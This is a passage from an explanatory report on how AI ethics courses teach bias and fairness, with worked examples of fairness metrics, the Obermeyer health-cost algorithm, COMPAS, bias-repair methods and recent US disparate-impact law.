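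These scores are less trustworthy than scores from four human reviewers would have been. The simulated head of department gave much lower marks than the simulated instructor for how accessible the course materials were, and Andrews and colleagues suggest that administrators give accessibility less priority. But the difference might only reflect the priorities set in each prompt. The model was also bad at counting and at one point invented syllabi. The team checked the model's counts by hand, yet the paper still reports ethics as a focus of two of the six undergraduate courses and, a few lines later, of 50% of them. One or two criteria are strange measures of justice. For example, a syllabus loses marks if it doesn't include the instructor's tenure status. With only 24 syllabi in the study, the findings are best treated as leads to check by reading the course materials.

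The evidence for a gap on the environment looks stronger. *Mapping Social and Environmental Dimensions in AI Ethics Education* (Hooper, 2026) also used 24 syllabi, from 2023 to 2025, but a person coded them and a second scholar reviewed the decisions. Of the 285 topics, 194 (68%) concerned effects on people and society and nine (3%) concerned the environment. Garrett and colleagues had found almost nothing on sustainability in 2020, before the boom in generative AI drew attention to how much power data centres use. UNESCO's MOOC has a module on environmental sustainability, which puts it ahead of most campus courses on this subject.

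### The charge that computer science shuts others out

In *You Can't Sit with Us* (2021), Raji, Scheuerman and Amironesei reviewed AI ethics syllabi and argued that computer science teaches ethics through an "exclusionary pedagogy". They say the field takes from ethics whatever it can turn into a computational problem and ignores the rest, including how philosophers, historians and social scientists arrive at knowledge. Students then learn to undervalue those disciplines, and may come to believe in "ethical unicorns", technologists who can handle the ethics of a system without help. The people a system affects have even less say than scholars in those disciplines. Raji and her co-authors want computer scientists to design and teach courses with colleagues from other fields, as equals.

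Departments outside computer science teach many AI ethics courses. Humanities departments taught 37% of the 166 courses in the international sample, compared with 43% for computer science. In Hooper's more recent sample, 14 of the 24 courses came from outside science and engineering. But the criticism that other disciplines are absent is about teaching within computer science, and a philosophy course doesn't help a programmer who never takes it. Only 17% of the 166 courses involved more than one department. The criticism fits the technical courses that left ethics until the last two classes well.

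Faculty from different disciplines teach some courses together. *Inside the Data Science Ethics Syllabi*, a collection of course outlines, includes a Swarthmore College seminar taught by a computer scientist and a philosopher. Two political scientists and a computer scientist teach a course at Stanford.

The surveys contain less about affected people. Andrews and colleagues found that only one of the three most common main textbooks had an author from a group underrepresented in mathematics and computing. One of the 51 courses in Garrett's sample mentioned accessibility for disabled people. Both findings fit what Raji and her co-authors would expect, but neither is conclusive, because a syllabus may not list guest speakers and a count of textbooks could easily miss someone like the legal aid lawyer at Montreal's summer school.

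The University of Amsterdam requires all its AI master's students, about 150 a year, to take a technical course on fairness, accountability, confidentiality and transparency. Students had asked for a course on responsible AI. They spend a month in groups rebuilding a published algorithm, for example one meant to make decisions fairer, and testing whether it works as its inventors claimed. Lucic and colleagues chose this format partly because they feared that technical students would see a compulsory course on law and philosophy as a distraction from their main subject. Students who find that they can't reproduce the results of a well-known fairness method learn some scepticism about technical fixes while still doing computer science.

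I expect this to win over more programmers than a compulsory philosophy seminar would. But it doesn't fully answer the criticism, because students can't learn whether an algorithm should have been built by reproducing it. The Amsterdam team seems to accept this, since they invited a lecturer from the law department to speak on accountability and say they would like to include more non-technical perspectives.

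Among online courses, the charge hardly fits Helsinki's, which had a philosopher in charge of its content.

### MOOCs, chatbots and agents

These surveys cover few of the project manager's options. Hooper and Lunn excluded MOOCs, and so did Hooper two years later. The other teams collected university syllabi and reported no separate results for MOOCs.

The closest thing to a survey of MOOC content is a dataset by Rachmann (2023), *Content search "Ethics software" on MOOCs, esp. edX & Coursera*, which covers software in general. Rachmann searched six platforms for "ethics software". Udemy returned 3,998 courses, Coursera 49 results, edX 10, FutureLearn 8 and Udacity 1. Khan Academy returned 19 items, none of which was a course. Rachmann couldn't tell whether the platforms had looked for both words or either one, so the totals reflect how the search engines work more than how many courses exist.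 The final sample came only from edX and Coursera.

This gap is odd because MOOCs should be easier to survey than campus courses. MOOC providers publish outlines to attract learners, whereas Javed and colleagues found that many universities keep syllabi on internal systems. Findings about campus courses may not apply to MOOCs, which are open to everyone, because MOOC instructors can't assume that learners know what a model is, as a lecturer teaching computer science students can.

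The surveys also lag behind the technology. Hooper and Lunn found that syllabus topics changed from 2023 onward, after the release of ChatGPT, although data, bias, privacy and fairness remained the most common. The Indian sample dates from June 2025, two and a half years after that release. Eight of its 75 courses (11%) covered problems specific to generative AI, including misinformation and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will read. The figure would probably be higher for standalone courses, which have more room for new material.

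The surveys barely cover AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Hooper names agents as one reason for growing concern about AI but leaves them out of a checklist of more than 30 possible course topics. None of the other surveys has a category for them either. The newest syllabi in any of these samples date from 2025, so nobody has yet counted how many courses added agents in 2026.

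Some older course material still applies to AI agents. Suppose the city replaces its heart-disease software with an agent that reads the health files, picks a cut-off, writes the letters and books the appointments. A course on accountability would have taught the project manager to ask who is responsible for a wrong letter. But most examples in such courses assume that an official chose the cut-off, and she might find that no person chose this one.

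## Bias: what the courses mean by it and where they say it comes from

Bias was the most common topic in the American standalone courses that Garrett and colleagues counted, but the word has at least three meanings. *Statistical bias* is systematic error, in which a measurement or model is repeatedly wrong in the same direction. *Social bias* is prejudice or stereotypes in what people think or write. *Discrimination* is wrongful or unlawful treatment of people because of the group they belong to.

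Course material from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, traces the word "bias" to the game of bowls, where a lopsided ball rolls in a curve. The word took on its statistical meaning around the start of the 20th century.

Suppose the heart-disease software has a statistical bias: it was trained on records made when more people smoked, so it now scores every resident 0.03 too high. If the city notices and raises the cutoff for sending letters from 0.15 to 0.18, it invites the same people it would have invited with correct scores, and it has treated nobody unfairly.

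Suppose that women at an engineering firm leave early because male colleagues harass them. A model that predicts how long applicants will stay would correctly give women lower scores. It would have no statistical bias, but using it to turn women away would be discrimination, and making the model more accurate wouldn't change that.

Courses often mix these meanings. Slides from the University at Buffalo separate statistical bias from the "colloquial" question of whether a model is fair, but that question covers both stereotypes and discrimination. Thomas (2020) wrote the chapter *Data Ethics*, based on her data ethics course, for a book by fast.ai, a group that teaches deep learning. She says that data ethicists mean the social science concept of bias, not the statistical one, but several of her examples are systematic errors that a statistician would also call bias. A project manager who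 asks a supplier whether its software is biased should therefore say which kind she means, because the supplier may truthfully answer "no" about a different kind.

### Six sources, from the world to the decision

The Buffalo slides then list six sources of bias from Suresh and Guttag's *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), which is required reading in fast.ai's *Syllabus*. Suresh and Guttag, computer scientists at MIT, thought that blaming "biased data" was too vague to suggest a solution.

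Their revised version, *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2021), illustrates this with two colleagues at a hospital. One builds a model to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women. She adds records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. The other builds a model to rate job applicants and finds that it gives women lower ratings. He also adds more records of women, but the model doesn't improve, because his labels are ratings people gave and the new records contain the same prejudice as the old ones.

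*Historical bias* exists before anyone collects data. It arises when the records are accurate and the problem lies in the world they describe. In 2018, women ran 5% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. An image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would be accurate, but it might still reinforce a stereotype. Suresh and Guttag don't say what the right percentage is, and would leave that judgement to a range of people, including those affected. Google has since raised the share of women in its results.

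*Representation bias* enters when somebody chooses whose data to collect. About 45% of the 1.2 million pictures in ImageNet, a dataset used to train image recognition, came from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China. Models trained on it were worse at recognising a bridegroom in pictures from India or Pakistan. Even a sample that matches the population perfectly can include too little data on a small group, such as pregnant people if they are 5% of the patients.

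*Measurement bias* arises when the recorded quantity is a poor substitute for the one that matters, and poorer for some groups than for others. Thomas describes a model built to find what predicts a stroke. Only the top two predictors were related to strokes. The others mostly identified people who go to the doctor, because a stroke is recorded only if a doctor diagnoses it. The heart-disease software has the same weakness. Random recording errors matter less, since they tend to cancel out given enough data.

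*Aggregation bias* comes from fitting one model to groups for whom the same fact means different things. Doctors use a blood measure, HbA1c, to diagnose diabetes, but HbA1c levels differ in complex ways between ethnic groups and between men and women. A single model may suit no group well, even if every group is equally represented in the data.

*Evaluation bias* arises during testing. Dark-skinned women made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of two common benchmarks (standard sets of test pictures) for face-analysis software, so a product could fail badly on their faces and still get an excellent overall score. Thomas recounts that when researchers tested the groups separately, IBM's system made errors on 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.3% of lighter-skinned men. A year later the companies had nearly closed the gap, which counts against some people's explanation that dark skin is hard for the software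 to read.

*Deployment bias* appears when people use a system for something other than its purpose. American courts use scores that estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Some judges have used them to help decide the length of a sentence, which the scores were never designed for. An insurer that used the city's heart-disease scores to set premiums would make the same kind of mistake.

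The 2021 version added a seventh source, *learning bias*, which comes from the goal engineers set in training. For example, a model designed to be small and fast has limited capacity, so it tends to keep common patterns and lose rare ones.

Suresh and Guttag also put the scheme into symbols. Let *X* be the true facts about people and *Y* the true outcomes. A sampling function *s* picks the people who end up in the data. A function *r* turns the true facts into recorded ones, *X′*, and a function *t* turns the true outcomes into recorded ones, *Y′*. The model then learns a function *f* from *X′* to *Y′*, and a final function *h* turns its output into a decision, often with a human involved. Collecting more data changes only *s*, so it helped the first colleague, whose sample was at fault, but not the second, whose problem was in *t*, the step from true ability to a manager's rating.

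The categories overlap, as Suresh and Guttag acknowledge. Historical bias differs from the others because finding it requires a judgement about what is wrong with the world, which an engineer can't get from a dataset. She can look for an unrepresentative sample or a bad substitute by comparing the data with the world.

### The algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

The standard teaching case is an American health-care algorithm. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader for data science students at New York University, reprints the study in full.

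Hospitals used the algorithm to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type scored about 200 million people in the United States each year. At the large academic hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, the software prompted their doctor to consider enrolling them.

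Obermeyer and colleagues had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. They also had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and what it was trained to predict, which outside researchers almost never get. At the score where automatic enrolment began, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure and more severe diabetes at the same score.

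To see how much this mattered, the researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real programme would probably achieve a smaller increase, because it would have to predict patients' illnesses, while the simulation used their actual ones.

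The bias came from the label, which is the outcome an algorithm is trained to predict. The manufacturer had chosen the next year's medical costs, on the reasonable assumption that sicker people cost more. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Lack of insurance doesn't explain the gap, because all the patients were insured. Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, such as transport and time off work, and to discrimination by doctors and Black patients' lower trust in the health system.

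The algorithm predicted costs well for both groups, so an auditor who checked only those predictions would have passed it. At the median score, later costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients.

The algorithm was biased even though the manufacturer had left race out of its inputs. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one sees specialists less often and so costs $7,200 a year instead of $9,000. Because the model is trained to predict cost, it learns to give that patient a lower score, and the insurance claims contain enough about past care for it to do so without knowing anyone's race. Even a perfect forecast of cost would rank that patient as needing less care than the other.

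The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's data. They left race out of all three and changed only the label.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs in its top 3% of patients | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
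| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-scoring group. But the model also identified fewer of the most expensive patients, which might be a drawback for a hospital that mainly wants to save money.

Doctors corrected little of the bias. The patients they enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Human review therefore offers little protection when the reviewer starts from the same misleading score.

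The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country and got the same result. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a label that combined cost with health, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* interprets the case as a possible failure of knowledge among data scientists, ethics staff and doctors. That may be partly right, and it is a good argument for courses, but predicting cost was normal in the industry. The Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms by how accurately they predicted cost. Training one hospital's staff wouldn't have changed that practice, although someone who had taken a course might have asked the supplier what the label was. The article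 also treats the finding as limited to one medical centre, overlooking the manufacturer's national check.

An MIT course was still teaching the study in autumn 2025, according to slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, the university's free archive of course materials. In *Replication Study*, a Middlebury College assignment, computer science students plot risk scores against chronic illnesses for each race and reproduce the main finding. This is probably a better lesson than reading about the finding, because students see the gap between the two lines in their own chart.

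### Three ways to teach it

Class Central lists four modules for the Montreal MOOC. They begin with types of bias and fairness criteria, then turn to fields where researchers have found problems, including work, the legal system, public policy and health. The third module covers two institutional remedies, Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment and the Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI. The fourth covers technical remedies, dealing with gender bias in text and fairness constraints in graph embeddings, which represent the members of a network as lists of numbers.

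This order is sensible because learners see what governments can require before they reach the code, so they are less likely to think of bias as a software bug. The project manager could stop after the third module and miss little that she needs.

Class Central's *Intro to AI Ethics* describes a course from Kaggle, Google's platform for data science competitions and short courses, in which learners investigate a simple model that identifies toxic text. The model was trained on comments from news sites and scores about 58,000 words by how toxic each seems. It classifies 93% of the test comments correctly, and the ten words it scores as most toxic are unsurprising ones like "stupid" and "idiot". Learners then type in their own sentences. The model marks "I have a muslim friend" as toxic but not "I have a christian friend". It also marks the sentence as toxic when the friend is black but not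 when the friend is white.

Anyone who looked only at the 93% figure would have missed this, so the exercise also teaches evaluation. It is harder to say which kind of bias caused the fault. Kaggle attributes a similar example to historical bias, because the online community was hostile to Muslims. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, a teaching page about another toxicity model, attributes the fault to training data that was correctly labelled but had too few harmless comments mentioning a religion or race. The two diagnoses may lead to the same repair, since Suresh and Guttag note that engineers can sometimes counter historical bias by deliberately sampling unevenly. Here they could add harmless comments until the word "muslim" no longer predicted abuse.

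The fast.ai material adds *feedback loops*, in which a model's output shapes the data it learns from next. Thomas, who gave the opening keynote at the Montreal summer school and teaches on its MOOC, uses the example of Meetup, a site for finding local events. Men showed more interest than women in tech events, so an algorithm might recommend fewer tech events to women. Fewer women would then hear about the events and attend, and the next data would make women look even less interested. Meetup's engineers kept gender out of that part of the model to avoid this loop. Thomas gives no figures on whether this worked, and other data, such as a member's past events, could still reveal gender.

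A loop could easily form in the heart-disease example too. Residents with high scores get check-ups and some are diagnosed, while any disease among residents with low scores goes unrecorded because they aren't invited. If the city retrains the software on those records, the software will learn that the people it overlooked were healthy. The city could break the loop by also inviting a few low-scoring residents at random.

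### Bias in text that nobody scores

These lessons work best when a model produces a score or a category, because someone can compare the results for different groups. The same chatbot might write a job advert and summarise a patient's file, so there may be no single decision to audit.

Suresh and Guttag borrow a distinction from earlier researchers between *allocative harm*, which withholds something from people, such as a loan or a job, and *representational harm*, which demeans or stereotypes them, even if nobody loses anything tangible. Their example is a search engine that shows more adverts about criminal records when someone searches for African American names. The stereotype is harmful even if no lender sees the adverts, and if a lender does see them and refuses a loan, the harm is also allocative.

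Courses used language examples before chatbots became popular. Thomas describes how Google Translate translated a Turkish pronoun that can mean "he" or "she" as "he" for jobs associated with men and "she" for jobs associated with women. Recent courses seem to extend the old scheme more than they replace it. Slides from the University of Edinburgh follow the 2021 version, and a collection of teaching cases that MIT OpenCourseWare dates to spring 2026 includes one by Suresh and Guttag on sources of harm. The agenda for a lecture in Freire's *DATASCI 185* at Emory University covers five of the original six sources and includes the question of whose values AI encodes when it makes decisions.

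Parts of the scheme carry over easily. Text from the past contains the stereotypes of its time, and there is much less text in some languages and from some communities than others. Deployment bias is harder to identify because it means a mismatch between intended and actual use, and a chatbot has no single intended use.

*Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations* (2025), by Bai, Wang and colleagues, shows one way to audit a model that isn't built to make a particular decision. The researchers adapted methods that psychologists use to detect prejudice people don't admit to. In one test, a model had to match words with social groups, and in another it had to choose between two people for different roles. They tested eight models that companies had trained to avoid offensive answers, and found widespread stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, even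 though such models can look unbiased when asked directly. Companies have since replaced those models, so the results are weak evidence about today's chatbots, but the method still works as a classroom exercise. Its weakness is that it forces the model to choose, whereas a clerk who asks for a letter about one resident isn't asking it to compare two people.

A test closer to the clerk's work would change one detail and keep everything else the same. Kusner and Loftus, whose article is also in Stoyanovich and Wood's reader, suggest creating two patient profiles that are identical except for the names, each typical of a different ethnic group, and comparing the treatment recommendations. The project manager could do this with a chatbot that drafts letters to residents, using several pairs of names and repeating each request, since a chatbot's wording varies even when the request doesn't. Kusner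 and Loftus warn that such experiments can underestimate discrimination, because few aspects of ethnicity are as easy to change as a name.

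## Fairness metrics: definitions, a worked example and why they conflict

Courses teach *fairness metrics* so that learners can check whether a particular system treats two groups of people fairly, which they can't tell just from knowing where bias comes from. These metrics are formulas that compare a model's decisions or errors across groups. Courses often use loans as an example because the decision is yes or no and the lender eventually finds out whether a borrower repaid.

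Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a loan, and 50 in A and 20 in B would repay it. The share who would repay is the group's *base rate*, so the base rate is 50% for A and 20% for B. A model scores the applicants, and the lender approves everyone above a cut-off.

An approved applicant who would repay is a *true positive* (TP), and one who would default is a *false positive* (FP). A refused applicant who would have repaid is a *false negative* (FN), and one who would have defaulted is a *true negative* (TN). "Positive" only means that the model's output is yes. A loan applicant wants a yes, but in a criminal court a yes usually means "high risk", and a false positive may keep a harmless person in jail.

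The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of repayers whom the lender approves, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of defaulters whom it approves. If the TPR is 80% and the FPR is 20% in both groups, the lender approves 50 people in A and 32 in B.

| | Approved in A | Refused in A | Approved in B | Refused in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 40 | 10 | 16 | 4 |
| Would default | 10 | 40 | 16 | 64 |

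Computer scientists call the four counts for one group a *confusion matrix*.

### Seven definitions of fairness

The first six criteria below each require some quantity to be the same in both groups. Unawareness instead restricts which inputs the model may use. *N* is the number of applicants in a group.

| Criterion | In words | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Same share of applicants approved | (TP + FP) / N | 50% | 32% |
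| Equal opportunity | Same share of repayers approved | TPR = TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% |
| Equalized odds | Same share of repayers approved, and same share of defaulters approved | TPR, and FPR = FP / (FP + TN) | 80%, 20% | 80%, 20% |
| Predictive parity | Same share of approved applicants repay | PPV = TP / (TP + FP) | 80% | 50% |
| Equal accuracy | Same share of applicants decided correctly | (TP + TN) / N | 80% | 80% |
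| Calibration | People with the same score repay equally often | Repayers with score *s* / everyone with score *s*, for every *s* | Needs scores | Needs scores |
| Unawareness | The model doesn't use the group | Score = *f*(*X*), with the group left out of *X* | Not visible in counts | Not visible in counts |

PPV stands for *positive predictive value*. Course notes often write the same criteria as probabilities. Demographic parity becomes P(Ŷ = 1 | A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | B), where Ŷ = 1 means approval and the vertical bar means "given that the applicant belongs to". In *Fairness Criteria*, a set of slides for an open MIT course, Teodorescu describes this as the outcome being independent of the group.

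The lender meets equal opportunity, equalized odds and equal accuracy, but fails demographic parity and predictive parity. An applicant from B could complain, correctly, that the lender approves 32% of her group and 50% of the other. The lender could answer, also correctly, that half the people it approved in B will default, and argue that it has been generous to them if anything.

According to Dalhousie University's 2026 course module *Algorithmic bias & fairness frames*, demographic parity makes sense when the opportunity itself should be spread equally, such as the chance to see a job advert. It is also easy to check, because it requires only the decisions. Error-based criteria require the outcomes as well, and a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. In real life, the "refused" columns in the first table would therefore be estimates.

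For the heart-disease software, equal opportunity would mean that the letters reach the same share of future patients in every group. Equalized odds would also require that they reach the same share of healthy people in every group.

A model can easily satisfy equal accuracy and still be useless. A lesson from the Alan Turing Institute describes 100 patients, two of whom have a disease. A model that labels everyone healthy is 98% accurate but misses both of them. Group B has a milder version of the same problem. A lender that refused all 100 applicants would be right about 80 of them, which is as accurate as it is now, but it would lose 16 good customers.

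Calibration and predictive parity are similar, but a model can satisfy the first without satisfying the second. Suppose the lender approves everyone who scores above 0.5, and the scores are calibrated, so a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of repaying in either group. If most approved applicants in A score 0.9 and most in B score 0.6, a much larger share of the approved applicants in A will repay, which violates predictive parity.

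Newcomers tend to suggest unawareness first, but it is the weakest criterion. In a racially segregated city, postcodes partly predict race, so the lender would also have to remove postcodes and any other data that indicates race. The American health-care algorithm was biased even though it did not use race as an input.

The names vary between courses. "Statistical parity" is the same as demographic parity, and "error rate balance" is the same as equalized odds.

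### Why the lender can't satisfy everyone

Suppose the lender then gets better information about group B, such as records of rent payments, and approves only 20 people in that group, of whom 16 repay. Nothing changes in group A.

| | A | B with 32 approved | B with 20 approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 50% | 32% | 20% |
| TPR | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| FPR | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| PPV | 80% | 50% | 80% |
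| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 92% |

Predictive parity now holds, because 80% of approved applicants repay in both groups. But the false positive rate is 20% in A and 5% in B, so equalized odds no longer holds. Accuracy is no longer equal either, and the gap in approval rates has grown.

This isn't an accident of the numbers. In a group of *N* applicants with base rate *p*, there are *pN* repayers and (1 − *p*)*N* defaulters. The lender approves a share TPR of the repayers and a share FPR of the defaulters, so TP = TPR × *pN* and FP = FPR × (1 − *p*)*N*. The definition of PPV means that FP / TP = (1 − PPV) / PPV. Putting the two counts into that ratio and rearranging gives:

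FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The false positive rate in A is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. In B with 20 approved, it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. If the PPV and the TPR are the same in both groups, only *p*/(1 − *p*), the odds of repaying, can differ, and when it does, the false positive rate differs too. Chouldechova (2017) published the formula and this consequence in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) reached the same conclusion at about the same time.

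The conflict disappears when base rates are equal, because *p*/(1 − *p*) is then the same in both groups. It also disappears with perfect prediction, when the lender approves every repayer and no defaulter. For yes-or-no decisions, the lender can even miss some repayers, as long as it approves no defaulters and the same share of repayers in each group. Few lenders can screen out every defaulter, but one that did, and approved 40 repayers in A and 16 in B, would have a PPV of 100%, an FPR of zero and a TPR of 80% in both groups.

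Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about the scores themselves, before anyone picks a cut-off. They wanted three things at once:

- calibration within each group, meaning that 70% of the people who score 0.7 repay;
- the same average score for repayers in both groups;
- the same average score for defaulters in both groups.

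Let *y* be the average score of repayers in a group and *x* the average score of defaulters. If the scores are calibrated, the group's average score equals its base rate *p*, so *py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*, which gives *x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*). If repayers average 0.6 in both groups, defaulters must average 0.4 in A and 0.1 in B. When repayers' averages match across groups, defaulters' averages can also match only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect (*y* = 1 and *x* = 0).

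Kleinberg and his co-authors also showed that scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only when the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The theorem applies to any method of assigning scores, including scoring by a panel of human loan officers.

Demographic parity also conflicts with equalized odds. A group's approval rate is TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the group's base rate. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR but different base rates, their approval rates can match only when TPR = FPR. The lender would then approve repayers and defaulters at the same rate, as it would if it approved applicants at random.

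### COMPAS

Courses often teach the conflict through COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants by how likely they are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed scores from Broward County, Florida, covering over 7,000 arrests made during 2013 and 2014. It concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. Among those who did reoffend, Black defendants were about half as likely as white ones to have been rated low risk.

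Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity. Among defendants it rated high risk, similar shares of Black and white people reoffended. Other researchers found that COMPAS was also well calibrated.

Chouldechova reanalysed the data, using 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants, and confirmed both sides' findings. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones, so the odds of reoffending were 0.51/0.49 = 1.04 and 0.39/0.61 = 0.64. Even with the same PPV and TPR for both groups, the tool's false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual gap was larger, mainly because the tool also correctly flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders, and a higher TPR raises the FPR.

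Some critics blamed the imbalance on ProPublica's cut-off, which counted anyone scoring above 4 out of 10 as high risk, and preferred a cut-off of 7. Chouldechova found a large imbalance at that cut-off too.

To show the imbalance's possible effects, she considered a simple rule that gives a long sentence to everyone rated high risk and a short one to everyone else. Among defendants who wouldn't reoffend, the gap between the groups' average sentences is the difference between the long and short sentences multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With invented figures of 24 and 12 months for the sentences and 40% and 20% for the false positive rates, those in the group with the higher rate would serve 2.4 months more on average. If a high score instead brought help, such as a place in a support programme, the same imbalance would favour that group.

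The mathematics explains why the two sides reached different conclusions, but it doesn't show that Northpointe was right. A judge needs a score to mean the same thing for every defendant, while a defendant who won't reoffend cares more about the chance of being wrongly rated high risk. Kleinberg and his co-authors thought calibration was crucial for a risk tool but still considered it important to know about the unequal errors. The base rates are also open to dispute because they depend on arrests, and police may arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct.

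*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) credits the investigation with helping to drive interest in algorithmic fairness. It is also a good teaching case because ProPublica published the data, so learners can compute every disputed figure themselves.

### Repairing a model before, during or after training

Engineers can try to improve a metric at three points, and the loan example gives a rough idea of the price.

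*Before training*, engineers can change the data. One common method weights each past record so that group and repayment are no longer related. Suppose the lender's records have the same make-up as the 200 applicants. Seventy of those people would repay, so each group would contain 35 repayers if group made no difference. Each of the 50 repayers in A therefore gets a weight of 35/50 = 0.7, and each of the 20 repayers in B gets 35/20 = 1.75. Defaulters get a weight of 65/50 = 1.3 in A and 65/80 ≈ 0.81 in B.

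A model trained on the weighted records will tend to predict 35 repayers per hundred in each group. That may be closer to the truth if the old records were misleading. If they were sound, the model will predict 15 too many repayers per hundred in B and 15 too few in A, so it will no longer be calibrated.

*During training*, engineers can add a penalty for unfairness to the quantity the program minimises. Suppose the program can find nothing better than the two outcomes above. With 20 approvals in B, the lender makes 28 mistakes among the 200 applicants and the false positive rates are 15 percentage points apart. With 32 approvals in B, it makes 40 mistakes and the rates are equal. If the engineer sets the penalty at more than 0.8 mistakes per percentage point, the program will produce the outcome with 32 approvals.

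Equalising the error rates adds 12 bad loans, all in B, and leaves nobody in A better off. The 12 borrowers probably don't benefit either, since they will default. A model can always satisfy a penalty on unequal error rates by making more errors for the group that had fewer, so learners should look out for this whenever a supplier reports that it has closed a gap.

*After training*, engineers can leave the model alone and change the cut-offs. RBC Borealis' *Tutorial #1*, from a Canadian bank's AI research institute, sets up the problem with two populations whose credit ratings are distributed differently, so that one cut-off has different effects on each. Starting from 50 approvals in A and 32 in B, the lender could reach demographic parity in two ways:

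- It could approve 18 more people in B. Only four repayers are left there, so at least 14 of the new borrowers would default.
- It could approve 18 fewer in A. Only ten of the people it approved there would default, so it would have to turn away at least eight good customers.

Changing the cut-offs takes little effort and works even on software that the lender bought and can't retrain. But it openly holds A and B to different standards, which a lender may find hard to defend in court. Fairlearn's *Credit Loan Decisions*, a tutorial for a free software toolkit, applies both a training-stage method and separate cut-offs to a credit model and compares the results with the original. That comparison is more useful than any general ranking of methods, because the trade-offs depend on the data.

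### The four-fifths rule

American courses usually add a simple test from employment law. A group passes if its selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. According to Stanford's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, the rule comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, where it was a benchmark for screening. In the loan example, group B's ratio is 32/50 = 0.64, so it fails. If the lender approved 20 people in B, the ratio would be 0.40. To pass, the lender would have to approve 40 people in B, at least half of whom would default.

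Failing the test doesn't make a practice illegal. Under *disparate impact*, a practice can be unlawful because it harms one group more, even if nobody intended that. Hinckley Allen's *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape*, a law firm's briefing, sets out three steps for employment cases. The person suing must show that a particular practice has an unequal effect. The employer can then show that the practice is related to the job and a business necessity. If the employer shows this, the person suing can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less unequal effects. The four-fifths ratio is mostly relevant to the first step.

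Passing doesn't make a practice legal either. Suppose the lender examined the finances of everyone in group A but filled 40 places in group B by lottery. The ratio would be exactly 0.80, but the lender would still be treating people differently because of their group, which is a separate kind of discrimination. The lottery would also probably select only about eight of B's 20 repayers.

The rule's official standing is also in doubt. On 9 June 2026 the US Justice Department declared the Uniform Guidelines unconstitutional. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency in charge of them, planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. By October the proposal was at the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact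 Guidance*. The employment discrimination law itself remains, so workers can still sue over disparate impact. Some states and cities also require bias audits of hiring software.

Loans come under different laws. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that a federal rule removed disparate impact from the regulation on equal credit, effective 21 July 2026. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, so this test may apply to a mortgage but not to a car loan. Civil rights and consumer groups have challenged the new rule in court. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes the most recent case, filed in Massachusetts on 29 October. A course recorded before 2026 may therefore teach outdated law, even if its arithmetic is correct.

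### What learners do with the metrics

Kaggle's free course has the most concrete exercise. *AI Fairness* by sourestdeeds reposts the lesson with its results. Learners get invented data on credit-card applicants, including income, children, car and home ownership, and membership of group A or B, which are about equal in size. The learners then look at three models in turn.

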